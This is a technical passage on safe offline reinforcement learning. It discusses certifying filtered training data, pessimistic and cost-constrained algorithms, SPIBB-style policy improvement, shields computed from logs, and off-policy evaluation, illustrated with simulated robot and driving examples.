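The formula limits the chance that the procedure issues a certificate and the certified selection has too large an unsafe share. The chance that a given certificate is wrong can be much higher, as the Ant certificates showed earlier. When Haroon and Fleming repeatedly drew new samples for HalfCheetah, the simulated running robot, the procedure certified a selection in 24% of draws. A fifth of those certificates were wrong, so false certificates occurred in about 5% of all draws, which is within the limit. For PointGoal1, in which a simple robot has to reach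 a goal while avoiding hazards, the procedure certified a selection in 65% of draws, and only 7% of the certificates were wrong.

As described earlier, dividing $\delta$ by the certification rate gives an upper limit on the chance that a given certificate is wrong. A developer with one sample can only estimate the rate, and Haroon and Fleming show how to do this from the same 200 labels. They checked the resulting limits in 40 cases. The limits were correct in all 24 cases where the procedure certified in at least a tenth of draws, but in only one of the other 16. When certificates were rare, the labels that produced one also led to an overestimate of the certification rate.

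### When refusal is inevitable

Because testing stops at the first failure, the procedure certifies a selection if and only if the strictest threshold passes. This makes the certification rate easy to predict for a known log. Let $m$ be the number of labelled trajectories in the strictest selection, $k$ the number of these that are unsafe, and $k_m$ the largest number that still passes, which is 4 when $m = 30$ in the example. Then

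$$\Pr[\text{certify}] = \sum_m \Pr(m)\,\Pr(k \le k_m \mid m),$$

and both probabilities on the right are hypergeometric. The score affects this rate only through the number of unsafe trajectories it lets into the strictest selection. For the selection of 150 with 30 labels, the chance of passing is:

| Unsafe trajectories among the 150 | Unsafe share | Chance of a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10% | 85% |
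| 30 | 20% | 23% |
| 38 | 25.3% | 7% |

If more than 25% of the strictest selection is unsafe, the chance of a certificate is at most 10%, however many trajectories the developers label. Refusing to certify is correct in this case, and the few certificates issued are mostly or entirely wrong. If less than 25% is unsafe, the chance of a certificate approaches 100% as the number of labels approaches the size of the log.

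The number of labels needed depends on how far the unsafe share is below the target. Haroon and Fleming call this difference the purity margin. PointGoal1, with a margin of 12.7 percentage points, needed 140 labels to be certified in half of all draws. HalfCheetah, with a margin of 6.1 points, needed about 500. For Swimmer, whose margin was 1.4 points, 3,200 labels were not enough.

To check that the margin itself was responsible, Haroon and Fleming removed safe or unsafe trajectories from nine logs to create 198 new ones with different margins. The procedure certified at most 8% of the time when the margin was zero or negative. Above zero, the rate rose steadily with the margin and reached nearly 100% at about 20 points. The formula's predictions differed from the observed rates by an average of one percentage point.

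A refusal can mean that the log contains too few safe trajectories or that the score fails to identify them. On BallRun, a task with a rolling ball, only 9% of the trajectories are safe. Even with a perfect score, at least 40% of the top-scoring 15% would be unsafe, so neither better scoring nor more labels could produce a valid certificate with these thresholds. The developers would have to collect safer data, start with a smaller selection and label more of it, or accept a higher $\alpha$.

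### How the guarantee held up

The logs come from Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They trained policies in simulation under different cost limits, recorded the trajectories, and removed those that were too similar in reward and cost. Each log is therefore a deliberately varied mixture of safe and unsafe behaviour. Certification depends on that mixture, so the rates reported for these tasks are weak evidence of how often a log of ordinary driving would pass.

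Haroon and Fleming tested the guarantee on 14 tasks, drawing 2,000 new samples for each combination of task, trained score and sample size. The highest rate of false certification, on the navigation task CarGoal1 with 400 labels, was 0.078, below the limit of 0.1. They kept the scores fixed during these draws, as the proof assumes. The test is therefore good evidence that the calculations and code are correct, but it does not check whether the assumptions would hold in practice.

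In the main experiments, the procedure certified selections for four of the fifteen tasks: HalfCheetah, Walker2d, CarGoal1 and PointGoal1. This partly reflects luck, because even on these tasks a different random sample would often have led to a refusal. The procedure certified nothing at $\alpha = 0.05$ and certified selections for eight of the nine tasks tested at $\alpha = 0.40$. But a selection that is up to 40% unsafe may be of little use, especially to a learner that favors the highest rewards in its training data.

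When the procedure could not certify a selection, it still trained a policy. It used the 200 labels to calculate a lower confidence limit on the share of safe trajectories in the whole log, then cloned that share of the log, starting with the highest-scoring trajectories. For instance, if 60 of the 200 labelled trajectories were safe, it would keep about the top 26%. It reported this selection as uncertified.

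Eight of the twelve policies that met the budget came from uncertified selections, so most of the safe policies did not need the certificate. Its main use is to help developers judge how far they can trust the composition of the data. Haroon and Fleming use it to decide whether to filter for reward as well. If a selection is certified, they keep the half with the highest rewards. When they applied the same filter to the uncertified selection for Hopper, the one-legged robot, the average cost rose from 3 to 82 against a budget of 20.

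### Why the method keeps or drops whole trajectories

Developers could instead keep the entire log and give more weight to its safer transitions. Haroon and Fleming tried this with weights of the form $e^{A/\beta}$, where $A$ estimates how much an action improves safety and $\beta$ controls how strongly the weights differ. They also replaced the learned value with the exact cost of each step to test whether errors in the learned value caused poor results.

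Even with exact costs, the weighted policies met the budget on only two of nine tasks. The average cost was 235 on HalfCheetah and 169 on Ant, against a budget of 20 for both. With the exact discounted cost of all future steps, they met the budget on only one task. Policies cloned only from the trajectories that were truly safe met it on eight of the nine.

For example, a robot walks down a corridor and chooses a safe or a risky action at each step. A single risky action puts the trip over budget. In the log, 20% of the trips come from an expert who always chooses safely, and the rest come from a policy that chooses safely 70% of the time. Across the log, the share of safe actions at each step is $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.7 = 76\%$.

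A clone whose only input is the robot's position cannot distinguish between the kinds of trip, so it chooses safely 76% of the time at every step. It completes a ten-step corridor without a risky action only $0.76^{10}$, or about 6%, of the time. Giving safe actions 20 times as much weight raises the share of safe choices to 98.4% per step. The clone then completes about 86% of ten-step trips safely, but almost no 1,000-step trips. A 90% chance of completing 1,000 steps safely would require a weight of about 3,000. If developers instead clone only the trips without a risky action, the clone always chooses safely.

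In this corridor, developers could also solve the problem by deleting every risky step, because the cost appears at the same moment as the mistake. On a road, the driver's mistake often comes before the cost. A clip that ends one second before a collision has no cost, but it may show the car approaching much too fast. When Haroon and Fleming cloned only short segments that were truly safe, the policies met the budget on two of fifteen tasks, compared with twelve for policies cloned from whole safe trajectories. *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification* describes another method that sorts whole trajectories into those that are safe and earn high rewards and those that are undesirable.

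Weighting single transitions worked better with the learned value than with the exact costs, and the weighted policies then met the budget on seven of the nine tasks. Haroon and Fleming suggest that this is because the learned value is low for states that lead up to a violation as well as for the violation itself. Several of these policies earned little reward, however. On Hopper, the weighted policy earned 76, compared with 998 for the policy cloned from selected trajectories. On PointGoal1, the weighted policy earned more than the clone and both stayed within budget, but the weighted policy came much closer to the limit. Selecting trajectories was more reliable across tasks, but it was not the best choice for all of them.

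These results are consistent with those on active sampling, which also gives extra weight to single transitions. Gupta and colleagues use active sampling to correct causal confusion, which a single transition can expose. In their traffic-light task, one correct recorded action at the front of the queue is evidence against relying on the coloured tile, even if the rest of the trip was unsafe. But an excessive cost can build up over many steps, so no single transition shows whether the whole trip stayed within budget.

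Developers could combine the two methods by selecting trajectories first and then sampling actively from the selection, though neither paper tests this. The filter might remove examples that active sampling needs. For example, the only recording of an emergency stop might come from a trip that later went over budget.

### Why clean data does not guarantee a safe policy

The certificate covers only the training data. One way to connect the data to the policy's cost is through the bound

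$$J_c(\pi) \le J_c(\pi_S) + 2H^2 c_{\max}\,\epsilon,$$

where $\pi_S$ is the behaviour recorded in the selection, $H$ is the number of steps, $c_{\max}$ is the largest cost of one step, and $\epsilon$ measures how far the clone's action probabilities are from those in the selection. With 1,000 steps, a maximum cost of 1 and an error of only 0.0001, the last term is 200, ten times the budget on the running tasks. As with the earlier bounds on cloning, the term grows with the square of the number of steps. The bound also requires a limit on the average cost of the selection, which a limit on the unsafe share does not provide. Haroon and Fleming tried certifying the average cost directly, but the procedure then issued certificates only for PointGoal1, in 5–8% of draws.

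On Swimmer, the clone with a cost of 58.9 against a budget of 20 was trained on the selection mentioned earlier that was only 14.5% unsafe. The procedure had not certified this selection, but its true unsafe share was below the 25% target, so a valid certificate for it would not have prevented the failure. A larger selection, ranked by the same scores, produced a clone with an average cost of about 15. According to Haroon and Fleming, the smaller selection lacked data that the clone needed. This explanation is plausible but not certain, because costs varied widely between training runs.

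A larger selection is not always safer. On Hopper, the clone had an average cost of 33 with the larger selection and 3 with the smaller one. Developers who cannot run the policies would have no clear way to tell whether a task resembled Swimmer or Hopper.

On three of the twenty tasks, even policies cloned from wholly safe data exceeded the cost budget, so perfect labels were not enough for these datasets and this way of cloning. The three tasks were Swimmer, with a cost of 36.8 against a budget of 20, and the navigation tasks PointButton2 and PointCircle2, with costs of 32.9 and 44.2 against a budget of 25. A low average cost in the data does not guarantee a safe clone either. When the researchers selected HalfCheetah trajectories with low rewards, the average recorded cost fell from 115 to 40, but the clone had a cost of 109, apparently because these trajectories contained no consistent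 behaviour to learn.

A policy can also be safer than the data it learned from. In the log for CarRun, a simple driving task, more than half the trajectories were unsafe, but a clone of the whole log had a cost of 0.7 against a budget of 10. Across 235 pairs of selections and clones, the unsafe share explained 41% of the variation in cost within tasks. Cleaner data therefore tends to produce safer policies, but a developer cannot infer a policy's cost from the data's certificate. Haroon and Fleming also calculate certificates for the finished policies, but this requires running them.

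Filtering can make a policy safe by making it much worse at its task. On DroneRun, a policy cloned from the whole log had a reward of 383 and a cost of 36.5, over the budget of 10. The filtered policy had zero cost, but its reward was only 42. Developers would not detect this loss of reward from the certificate or the cost budget.

### Simulated labels

In these experiments, Haroon and Fleming used the simulator's cost function instead of people to compare clips and to judge whether an episode had exceeded its budget. They did this to study the method without human error, and they acknowledge it as a limitation. The method is mainly useful when nobody can write down a reliable cost function, and no experiment has yet tested it in that situation.

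The choice of clips also depended on the simulator. Each pair came from trajectories with very low and very high total costs, which made the differences easier to learn. Developers without a cost function could not identify these trajectories. They could compare random clips, but more pairs might then look equally safe. They could instead ask people to judge whole episodes first, but this would require more labels.

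Errors in the comparisons pose little threat to the guarantee. When Haroon and Fleming reversed up to 30% of the answers, the rate of false certification never exceeded 10%. The reversals made the scores less accurate, but the over-budget labels were still correct. Errors in those labels would be much more serious. Suppose 60 of the 150 trajectories in a selection (40%) were over budget, but the labellers would miss half of them. The selection would appear to have only 30 unsafe trajectories, and with 30 labels it would have a 23% chance of passing.

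Developers may not need the comparisons. Haroon and Fleming trained a classifier directly on the 200 over-budget labels and used it to choose trajectories. The resulting policies met the budget on eleven of the fifteen tasks, compared with twelve for the full method. Training on all 200 labels leaves none for a fair test, which needs trajectories that were not used to train the classifier. But when the researchers trained on 100 labels and kept the other 100 for testing, this approach produced certificates about as often as the full method. For a team that can label whole episodes reliably, it would be a simpler way to get the same guarantee.

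## Training that stays close to the data

Even with well-chosen data, a learning algorithm can choose actions that the data hardly supports. Developers can reduce this risk during training by penalising uncertain actions, limiting the estimated cost, or keeping the behaviour policy wherever the log has too few examples to justify a change.

### How chance overestimates become bad choices

Actions that appear only rarely in the log cause an error similar to the one caused by the swerve in the first section, which never appeared at all. Suppose the usual action at a junction has a true value of 10 and appears 1,000 times, while ten other actions have a true value of 9 and appear four times each. If single outcomes have a standard deviation of 4, the average for the usual action will be very close to 10, but each rare action has a 31% chance of averaging more than 10. There is a 97.5% chance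 that at least one of them will. A learner that picks the action with the highest average will therefore almost always pick a worse one, even though no single estimate is biased.

Deng, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Spurious Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as a spurious correlation between uncertainty and choice. Let $\iota(s,a)$ be the correct training target for an action minus the target estimated from the log, so that it is negative where the estimate is too high. The learned policy $\hat\pi$ then falls short of the best policy by

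$$J(\pi_{\text{best}}) - J(\hat\pi) = -\sum_t \gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\iota(s_t,a_t)] + \sum_t \gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{best}}}[\iota(s_t,a_t)] + \text{optimisation error}.$$

The optimisation error is zero or negative if the policy always takes the action with the highest estimated value. The sum over the best policy's path reflects the limits of the data, and no algorithm can remove it. The main problem is the sum over the learned policy's own path, because the policy favours actions with high estimated values, and many of those estimates are too high.

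Pessimism removes this damage by subtracting a penalty $U(s,a)$ from each target. If the penalty is at least as large as the error, $\iota$ lies between 0 and $2U$, and its values along the learned policy's path can no longer add to the shortfall. The shortfall is then at most $2\sum_t \gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{best}}}[U(s_t,a_t)]$, so the log only needs good coverage of what the best policy would do. At the junction, subtracting two standard errors from every average cuts the chance of choosing a rare action from 97.5% to about 8%.

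A neural network does not come with standard errors. The algorithm that Deng and colleagues propose, SCORE, trains several Q-networks and uses the standard deviation $u$ of their estimates instead. The target for network $i$ is

$$y_i = r + \gamma\,Q_{\bar\theta_i}(s',a') - \beta\,u(s,a),$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Early in training the networks' disagreement is a poor measure of uncertainty, so SCORE also penalises the policy for departing from the recorded actions, and gradually reduces this second penalty towards zero. Deng and colleagues report leading scores on D4RL, a standard collection of logs from simulated tasks, at about 3.1 times the speed of the previous best method. Their convergence proof covers a simplified version of the algorithm.

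An uncertainty penalty supports the coverage claim only loosely, because the policy can still choose a rare action if its estimated value is high enough. The penalty does not support the budget claim. If the reward leaves out a kind of harm, a harmful action that appears thousands of times in the log has a precise estimate and therefore almost no penalty.

### The survival instinct

Pessimism can produce sensible behaviour even when the rewards are wrong. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the rewards in logs of the one-legged hopper with zeros, random numbers, or the true rewards multiplied by −1. A pessimistic algorithm called ATAC often learned to hop better from these logs than a clone, and its policies stayed upright for longer.

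Li and colleagues attribute this to the low value a pessimistic learner gives to anything outside the log, which leads it to choose actions that keep it among recorded states and actions for a long time. In effect, it maximises whatever reward it receives, subject to the constraint of never leaving the log. They call this the survival instinct. Recordings of the hopper end when it falls, so a policy that stays within the log must keep the hopper upright.

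Their theorem requires three main conditions:

- The log covers every state and action that the best policy would visit.
- The algorithm is sufficiently pessimistic. Li and colleagues prove that ATAC and several others can meet this condition.
- The data has a positive bias, meaning that any policy that stays within the log and does well on the wrong reward also does well on the true one.

The policy's shortfall in true reward and its chance of leaving the log then both approach zero as the log and the degree of pessimism grow. Even without positive bias, if the log contains only safe states and some policy can stay within them, the learned policy visits only safe states with high probability. The drivers who produced the log need not have driven safely, because developers can delete the unsafe states before training.

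Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 agents to see how widely pessimistic algorithms can learn good behaviour from wrong rewards. A simulated robot arm learned 15 tasks, each from 110 trajectories. A scripted expert produced ten of these, and the same expert produced the other 100 with heavy random noise added to its actions. On 50 new goals per task, ATAC and a similar algorithm, PSPI, generally succeeded at least as often with wrong rewards as a policy trained to imitate the recordings. On the simulated runner, however, policies trained on wrong rewards mostly did no better than the recorded behaviour. All of the runner's recordings last 1,000 steps, so their length is not a sign of quality. Conservative Q-learning failed almost completely with wrong rewards on the two-legged walker. Developers therefore cannot assume that every algorithm described as pessimistic will keep a policy close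 to the data when the rewards are wrong.

Li and colleagues also tested the safety result on logs from Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks with recorded costs. They deleted every transition with a cost and trained ATAC and PSPI on the rest. The policies did about as well as the best specialised algorithm for each task, and their costs were generally low, except on tasks that involve moving in a circle. The researchers call these results preliminary.

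This looks better than what Haroon and Fleming found when they cloned short safe segments. Pessimism may explain some of the difference. A clone copies the fast approach that came before a deleted collision. A pessimistic learner assigns a low value to the state that the approach leads to, because the data contain no continuation from it, and this lowers the value of the approach too. This explanation is tentative because the two experiments used different learners and filters.

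Staying close to the data can also preserve a harmful habit. Suppose every driver in a log overtakes cyclists with only half a metre to spare. The developers give each close pass a reward of −10, while waiting behind the cyclist would actually earn −2. Because nobody in the log waits, a pessimistic learner might value waiting at −50 and keep passing closely, even though the reward is correct. Li and colleagues warn that when the bias in the data conflicts with the user's intention, even the right reward does not lead to the right behaviour.

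A log can also have a harmful bias even when it contains the safe action. Suppose the recorder switches off with the engine. Drivers who stop on the hard shoulder when the engine overheats will then leave shorter recordings than drivers who carry on. A learner that treats whatever follows the end of a recording as unknown will prefer to carry on. Developers can prevent this by storing the reason each recording ended. In the robot arm experiments, a success marker made the learner treat a reached goal as lasting, so it did not penalise short successful trajectories.

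### Limits on estimated cost

If the log records a cost at every step, developers can train a second Q-function, $Q_c(s,a)$, to estimate future cost, then look for a policy that earns reward while keeping its estimated cost within the budget $b$. Several algorithms use per-step costs in this or a related way.

Constraints-penalised Q-learning (CPQ), by Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2022), raises the estimated cost of actions that do not resemble recorded ones, so that unfamiliar actions count as unsafe. Its reward target then includes future value only if the next action's estimated cost is within the limit:

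$$y = r + \gamma\,\mathbb{1}\{Q_c(s',a') \le b\}\,Q(s',a').$$

If rewards are never negative, an action that leads to unsafe choices loses all its future value.

COptiDICE, by Lee, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), learns a weight for each recorded step, equal to how often the new policy would visit that state and action divided by how often the log does. Weighted averages of the recorded rewards and harms then estimate the reward and harm the new policy would produce. The algorithm maximises the estimated reward while keeping a cautious upper estimate of the harm within the set limit, and a penalty keeps the new policy's visits close to the log's. Finally, it trains the policy to imitate the logged actions, using the same weights.

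The constrained decision transformer (CDT) treats choosing an action as a prediction problem. Training labels each recorded step with the total reward and total cost that followed it in the same trajectory, and a network learns to predict the action from these totals and the recent history. At deployment, the user sets a budget for total cost, such as 10, and the system subtracts each cost from it as it occurs. The user can change the budget without retraining the network. But the system has to measure costs as it runs, and there is no guarantee that the actual total will match the budget.

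Koirala, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, build the constraint into the set of actions a policy can express. They train a network that compresses an action into a short code $z$ and reconstructs the action from $z$ and the state. Each recorded action has the weight

$$e^{\lambda\,(V_c(s) - Q_c(s,a))},$$

where $V_c(s)$ is a typical future cost in that state. With $\lambda = 1$, an action whose expected cost is 2 below $V_c$ counts 7.4 times, and one whose cost is 2 above it counts 0.14 times. The most common codes therefore come to stand for low-cost actions. A second network then chooses the code that promises the most reward, and may choose only from the common ones.

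These weights compare an action with others in the same state, so if every recorded action in a state is dangerous, the network learns the least dangerous one. Haroon and Fleming used weights of the same form for their weighted clones, which usually went over budget when the weights came from exact costs. Their version lacked the additional safeguard of restricting the codes.

All these algorithms aim to keep the policy's cost within budget, but they enforce the limit on an estimate of that cost. Choosing among many actions by estimated cost favours those whose cost is underestimated by chance, just as choosing by estimated reward favours those whose reward is overestimated. CPQ, COptiDICE and the method of Koirala and colleagues each raise the cost estimate to counter this. None of them proves from the log that the finished policy is within budget, so developers still need a separate test.

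Per-step costs are often unavailable. Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026), in *OSIL*, ask only for a small set of trajectories that somebody has marked as undesirable, such as recordings of drivers who ran red lights. The rest of the log may mix safe and unsafe trips, but every trip should achieve its purpose, so that copying it also earns reward. OSIL proceeds as follows:

1. It trains a cost model that gives each step a number between 0 and 1, so that a marked trajectory usually has a higher total than one from the rest of the log. A second loss gives neighbouring steps of a trajectory similar internal descriptions.
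2. It trains $Q_c$ on these invented costs.
3. It clones the unmarked part of the log while limiting the policy's estimated cost. The weight on the cost rises or falls during training according to whether the estimate is above or below the limit.

Adjusting the weight automatically partly answers the objection that users cannot know how heavily to penalise harm. They still have to choose the limit, which is now on the cost model's learned scale rather than in collisions per trip. Burnwal and colleagues report that, in simulated tasks with speed limits or obstacles, OSIL was safer than the best competing method by a factor of nearly 2.8, averaged over five training runs. The cost model can also learn a spurious correlation, such as penalising darkness if most of the marked trips took place at night.

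### Copying the behaviour policy where data is scarce

A different approach, based on the no-worse claim, is to change the behaviour policy only where the log contains enough evidence. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) presents a version called SPIBB, which counts how often each action appears in each state. If the count is below a threshold $N$, the new policy takes that action with the same probability as the behaviour policy. The remaining probability goes to the action with the highest estimated value among those that meet the threshold.

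For example, suppose a log contains 100 visits to a junction and the threshold is 10:

| Action | Times recorded | Behaviour policy | Estimated value | Highest value only | SPIBB | Relaxed SPIBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake gently | 60 | 0.60 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep speed | 30 | 0.30 | 6 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Change lane | 8 | 0.08 | 9 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Brake hard | 2 | 0.02 | 1 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |

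An ordinary learner would always change lane, based on eight records. SPIBB keeps the probability of changing lane at 8% and adds the probability of gentle braking to that of keeping speed. The relaxed version may take a rare action less often than the behaviour policy did, but never more often. In this example, it stops braking hard because two drivers who did so had bad outcomes, which would be a mistake if they had braked to avoid a child.

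How large should the threshold be? If every action in every state appears at least

$$N = \frac{8V_{\max}^2}{\zeta^2(1-\gamma)^2}\,\ln\frac{2\,|\mathcal{S}|\,|\mathcal{A}|\,2^{|\mathcal{S}|}}{\delta}$$

times, the policy that looks best in a model estimated from the log is worse than the behaviour policy by at most $\zeta$, with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $|\mathcal{S}|$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible return. SPIBB lets some actions fall below $N$ and copies the behaviour policy for those. Its own guarantee permits a loss of

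$$\zeta = \frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{2\,|\mathcal{S}|\,|\mathcal{A}|\,2^{|\mathcal{S}|}}{\delta}} \;-\; \text{estimated improvement}.$$

Laroche and colleagues test SPIBB on a grid of 25 squares with four actions and $\gamma = 0.95$. The only reward is 1 for reaching the far corner, so $V_{\max} = 1$. The behaviour policy earns 0.4 and the best policy 0.6. To limit the loss to 0.1 with 95% confidence, the logarithm is 25.6 and

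$$N = \frac{8}{0.1^2 \times 0.05^2} \times 25.6 \approx 8.2 \text{ million}.$$

There are 100 combinations of square and action, so the log would need at least 820 million transitions, even for a problem this small.

In practice, researchers use far smaller thresholds. Laroche and colleagues use values such as 10 and 20, and *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) reports 10 as the best compromise. With $N = 20$, the square-root term on the grid is about 128. The guarantee then allows a loss of more than 100 from a policy that earns only 0.4, so it doesn't exclude any possible loss.

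The experimental results are much better than the bound. Laroche and colleagues repeated the grid experiment with 100,000 random logs and averaged the worst 1% of runs. An ordinary learner improved on the behaviour policy on average but sometimes failed badly, because even large logs contained some actions only once or twice. SPIBB stayed at or above the behaviour policy even in the worst runs, with slight exceptions at low thresholds and logs of ten trajectories. In a simulated helicopter task, they tested a neural-network version of SPIBB that counted similar recorded situations instead of exact matches. It improved the average result at every threshold from 1 upwards, and the result in the worst 10% of runs at thresholds of 8 and above.

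These experiments are good evidence for the rule itself, but the researchers had to run the policies to find out which thresholds were safe. A developer without a simulator has to choose between a threshold that has a useful proof but that almost no log can meet, and one that worked on other people's problems.

The relaxed version was even safer on the grid, although the later review *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (2022) confirms that it has no guarantee. It did better because the behaviour policy usually chose better-than-average actions, so the rare actions in the log tended to be bad and dropping them helped. When the logs came from random actions, the version with the guarantee did slightly better.

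SPIBB also needs the behaviour policy's probabilities, which nobody records for human drivers. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) proves that similar bounds hold with probabilities estimated from the log if there are finitely many states and actions.

### Changing only a few decisions

Sharma, Benac and colleagues (2024), in *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement*, avoid estimating the behaviour policy. Their method recommends an action only if the log contains it at least $N$ times in that state and its estimated value is at least that of the behaviour policy. In all other states it defers to whoever makes the decision now. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the loss is at most

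$$\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\ln\frac{C(N)}{\delta}},$$

where $C(N)$ is the number of combinations of state and action that appear at least $N$ times. The term $2^{|\mathcal{S}|}$ has gone, so adding states that nobody visits does not weaken the bound. On the grid of 25 squares, $C(N)$ is at most 100, and limiting the loss to 0.1 requires about 304,000 records of each action that the method may recommend. That is 27 times fewer than before but still a great many. Most of the remaining demand comes from the long horizon. With $\gamma = 0.5$, which gives little weight to anything more than a few steps ahead, about 3,000 records would be enough.

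Sharma and colleagues applied a version for continuous measurements to intensive-care patients with low blood pressure. It treats similar patients as being in the same state, and it required 50 similar cases for each recommendation. The method deferred to the doctors more than 95% of the time. It was the only method tested with better estimated results than the doctors', though the estimate came from the log rather than from new patients. Deferring this often leaves few enough recommendations for a doctor to review, but it isn't an option for a driverless car, which has nobody to defer to.

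A count threshold does not protect against hidden confounders. In the hospital log described earlier, the drug easily passes a threshold of 50 and looks better than current practice. Both SPIBB and the decision-point method would therefore give it to everyone, including the frail patients in world B. An uncertainty penalty would not prevent this either, because an average over 500 patients is fairly precise.

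### Shields computed from the log

SPIBB falls back on the behaviour policy, which helps only if that policy is safe. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a shield, a filter that removes actions with too high a risk of reaching an unsafe state. Shields usually require a known model of the dangers. Galesloot and colleagues compute one from the log:

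1. For each possible transition, estimate its probability and add a margin of $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta_T)/2n}$ on either side, where $n$ is how often the action appears in that state. The value $\delta_T$ is the permitted chance of error $\delta$ divided by the number of possible transitions.
2. Calculate each action's chance of reaching a target without passing through an unsafe state, assuming the worst probabilities within the margins now and the safest available actions afterwards.
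3. Remove every action for which this chance is not above $1-\theta$.
4. Remove the same actions from the behaviour policy, share their probability among the remaining ones, and run SPIBB.

The developers must know which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible, but they don't need to know how likely each transition is. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every action the shield allows then also meets the limit in the real environment.

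The margins are wide when data is scarce. A model with 50 states, four actions per state and four possible next states per action has 800 transitions. With $\delta = 0.1$ and 100 records of an action, the margin is 22 percentage points. Even if none of the 100 led to a collision, the worst case would still include a collision rate of at least 22%. To bring that below 1%, the developers would need more than 48,000 records of the action. If no action in a state meets the limit, the implementation allows the least risky one and any others close to it, but the guarantee assumes that every state has at least one action that meets the limit.

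The guarantee also does not cap the risk that builds up over many actions. The shield's calculation assumes that the policy will take the safest actions after the current one, and it leaves out risks already taken. Suppose a car passes five junctions, each with a shortcut that has a 10% chance of a crash and a detour that has none. With $\theta = 0.2$, the shield allows every shortcut, because a car that takes one and then only detours is safe 90% of the time. A car that takes all five is safe only $0.9^5$, or 59%, of the time. Galesloot and colleagues say they disregard past risk to keep the calculation manageable. The certificate by Jing and Nakahira avoids this problem, because its allowed actions never lower the average chance of staying safe.

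Galesloot and colleagues compared methods with and without the shield on four simulated problems, with 1,000 repetitions each. The shield helped most when logs were small. In the largest problem, a maze with two moving ghosts and about 118,000 states, the worst 1% of shielded runs earned more than the average unshielded run at every log size. On a frozen lake with holes in the ice, shielded policies trained on small logs stayed out of the holes but did not reach the goal. The researchers judged a policy unsafe if its average reward was negative, so they could miss one that occasionally falls in but earns enough to make up for it.

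On some problems, the shielded behaviour policy did worse with a larger log, because more data narrows the margins and a fixed $\theta$ then lets more actions through. A value of $\theta$ that suits a small log may therefore be too lenient for a large one. The shield also changes the improvement guarantee, which now compares the new policy with the shielded behaviour policy. If the shield has removed a useful action, the new policy may do worse at its task than the original drivers did.

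## Estimating a policy's safety before release

Pessimism, cost limits and shields use estimates made while the policy is still changing. Once training ends, developers can estimate how much harm the finished policy would cause and how uncertain that estimate is. Off-policy evaluation tries to do this from recorded trips by other drivers. Where the log is not enough, developers can add a simulator, and eventually they need a limited number of supervised runs.

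### Reweighting recorded trips

The hospital example used importance weighting for a single decision. For a whole trip, the derivation starts with the probability that a policy $\pi$ produces the trajectory $\tau$:

$$p_\pi(\tau) = d_0(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{H} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

For the behaviour policy, the formula is the same with $\pi_\beta$ in place of $\pi$. Dividing one by the other cancels the starting and transition probabilities and leaves the weight

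$$\rho_{1:H} = \prod_{t=1}^{H} \rho_t, \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

Developers can therefore compute the weight without knowing how the road or other drivers respond. If $C(\tau)$ is the total cost of a trip, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[\rho_{1:H}\,C] = \sum_\tau p_{\pi_\beta}(\tau)\,\frac{p_\pi(\tau)}{p_{\pi_\beta}(\tau)}\,C(\tau) = \sum_\tau p_\pi(\tau)\,C(\tau) = J_c(\pi).$$

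The average weighted cost of the recorded trips is an unbiased estimate of the new policy's cost if there is overlap and no hidden confounder. Replacing $C$ with the total reward gives an estimate of $J(\pi)$.

*Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Li, 2016) describes two refinements. A cost at step $t$ cannot depend on later actions, so developers can multiply it by $\rho_{1:t}$, the weight for the actions up to that point. They can also divide the weighted total by the sum of the weights instead of by the number of trips. The estimate then varies much less from one log to another. It is slightly biased, but the bias disappears as the log grows.

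### Combining the log with a model

Suppose drivers at a junction brake 80% of the time, at a cost of 2, and keep their speed 20% of the time, at a cost of 10. A new policy always keeps its speed, so its true cost is 10. Each record of keeping speed has a weight of $1/0.2 = 5$ and contributes 50, while each record of braking contributes 0. The expected average of these contributions is 10, which matches the true cost, but the estimate is noisy because each record contributes either 0 or 50.

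The doubly robust estimator starts from a model's prediction and uses the weighted records only to correct it. For a single decision, each record contributes

$$\hat V(s) + \rho\,\big(c - \hat Q_c(s,a)\big),$$

where $\hat Q_c(s,a)$ is the predicted cost of an action and $\hat V(s)$ is its average over the new policy's actions. At the junction, the result depends on the predicted cost of keeping speed as follows:

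| Predicted cost | Value of a record of keeping speed | Value of a record of braking | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0 | 10 | 400 |
| 9 | 14 | 9 | 10 | 4 |
| 30 | −70 | 30 | 10 | 1,600 |

The estimate is correct on average whatever the model predicts. A good prediction cuts the variance by a factor of 100, and a bad one quadruples it. If the model always predicts zero, the estimate is the same as ordinary importance weighting.

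Jiang and Li extend the formula to many steps by working backwards from the end of the trip. With $D_{H+1} = 0$, they calculate

$$D_t = \hat V(s_t) + \rho_t\,\big(c_t + D_{t+1} - \hat Q_c(s_t,a_t)\big)$$

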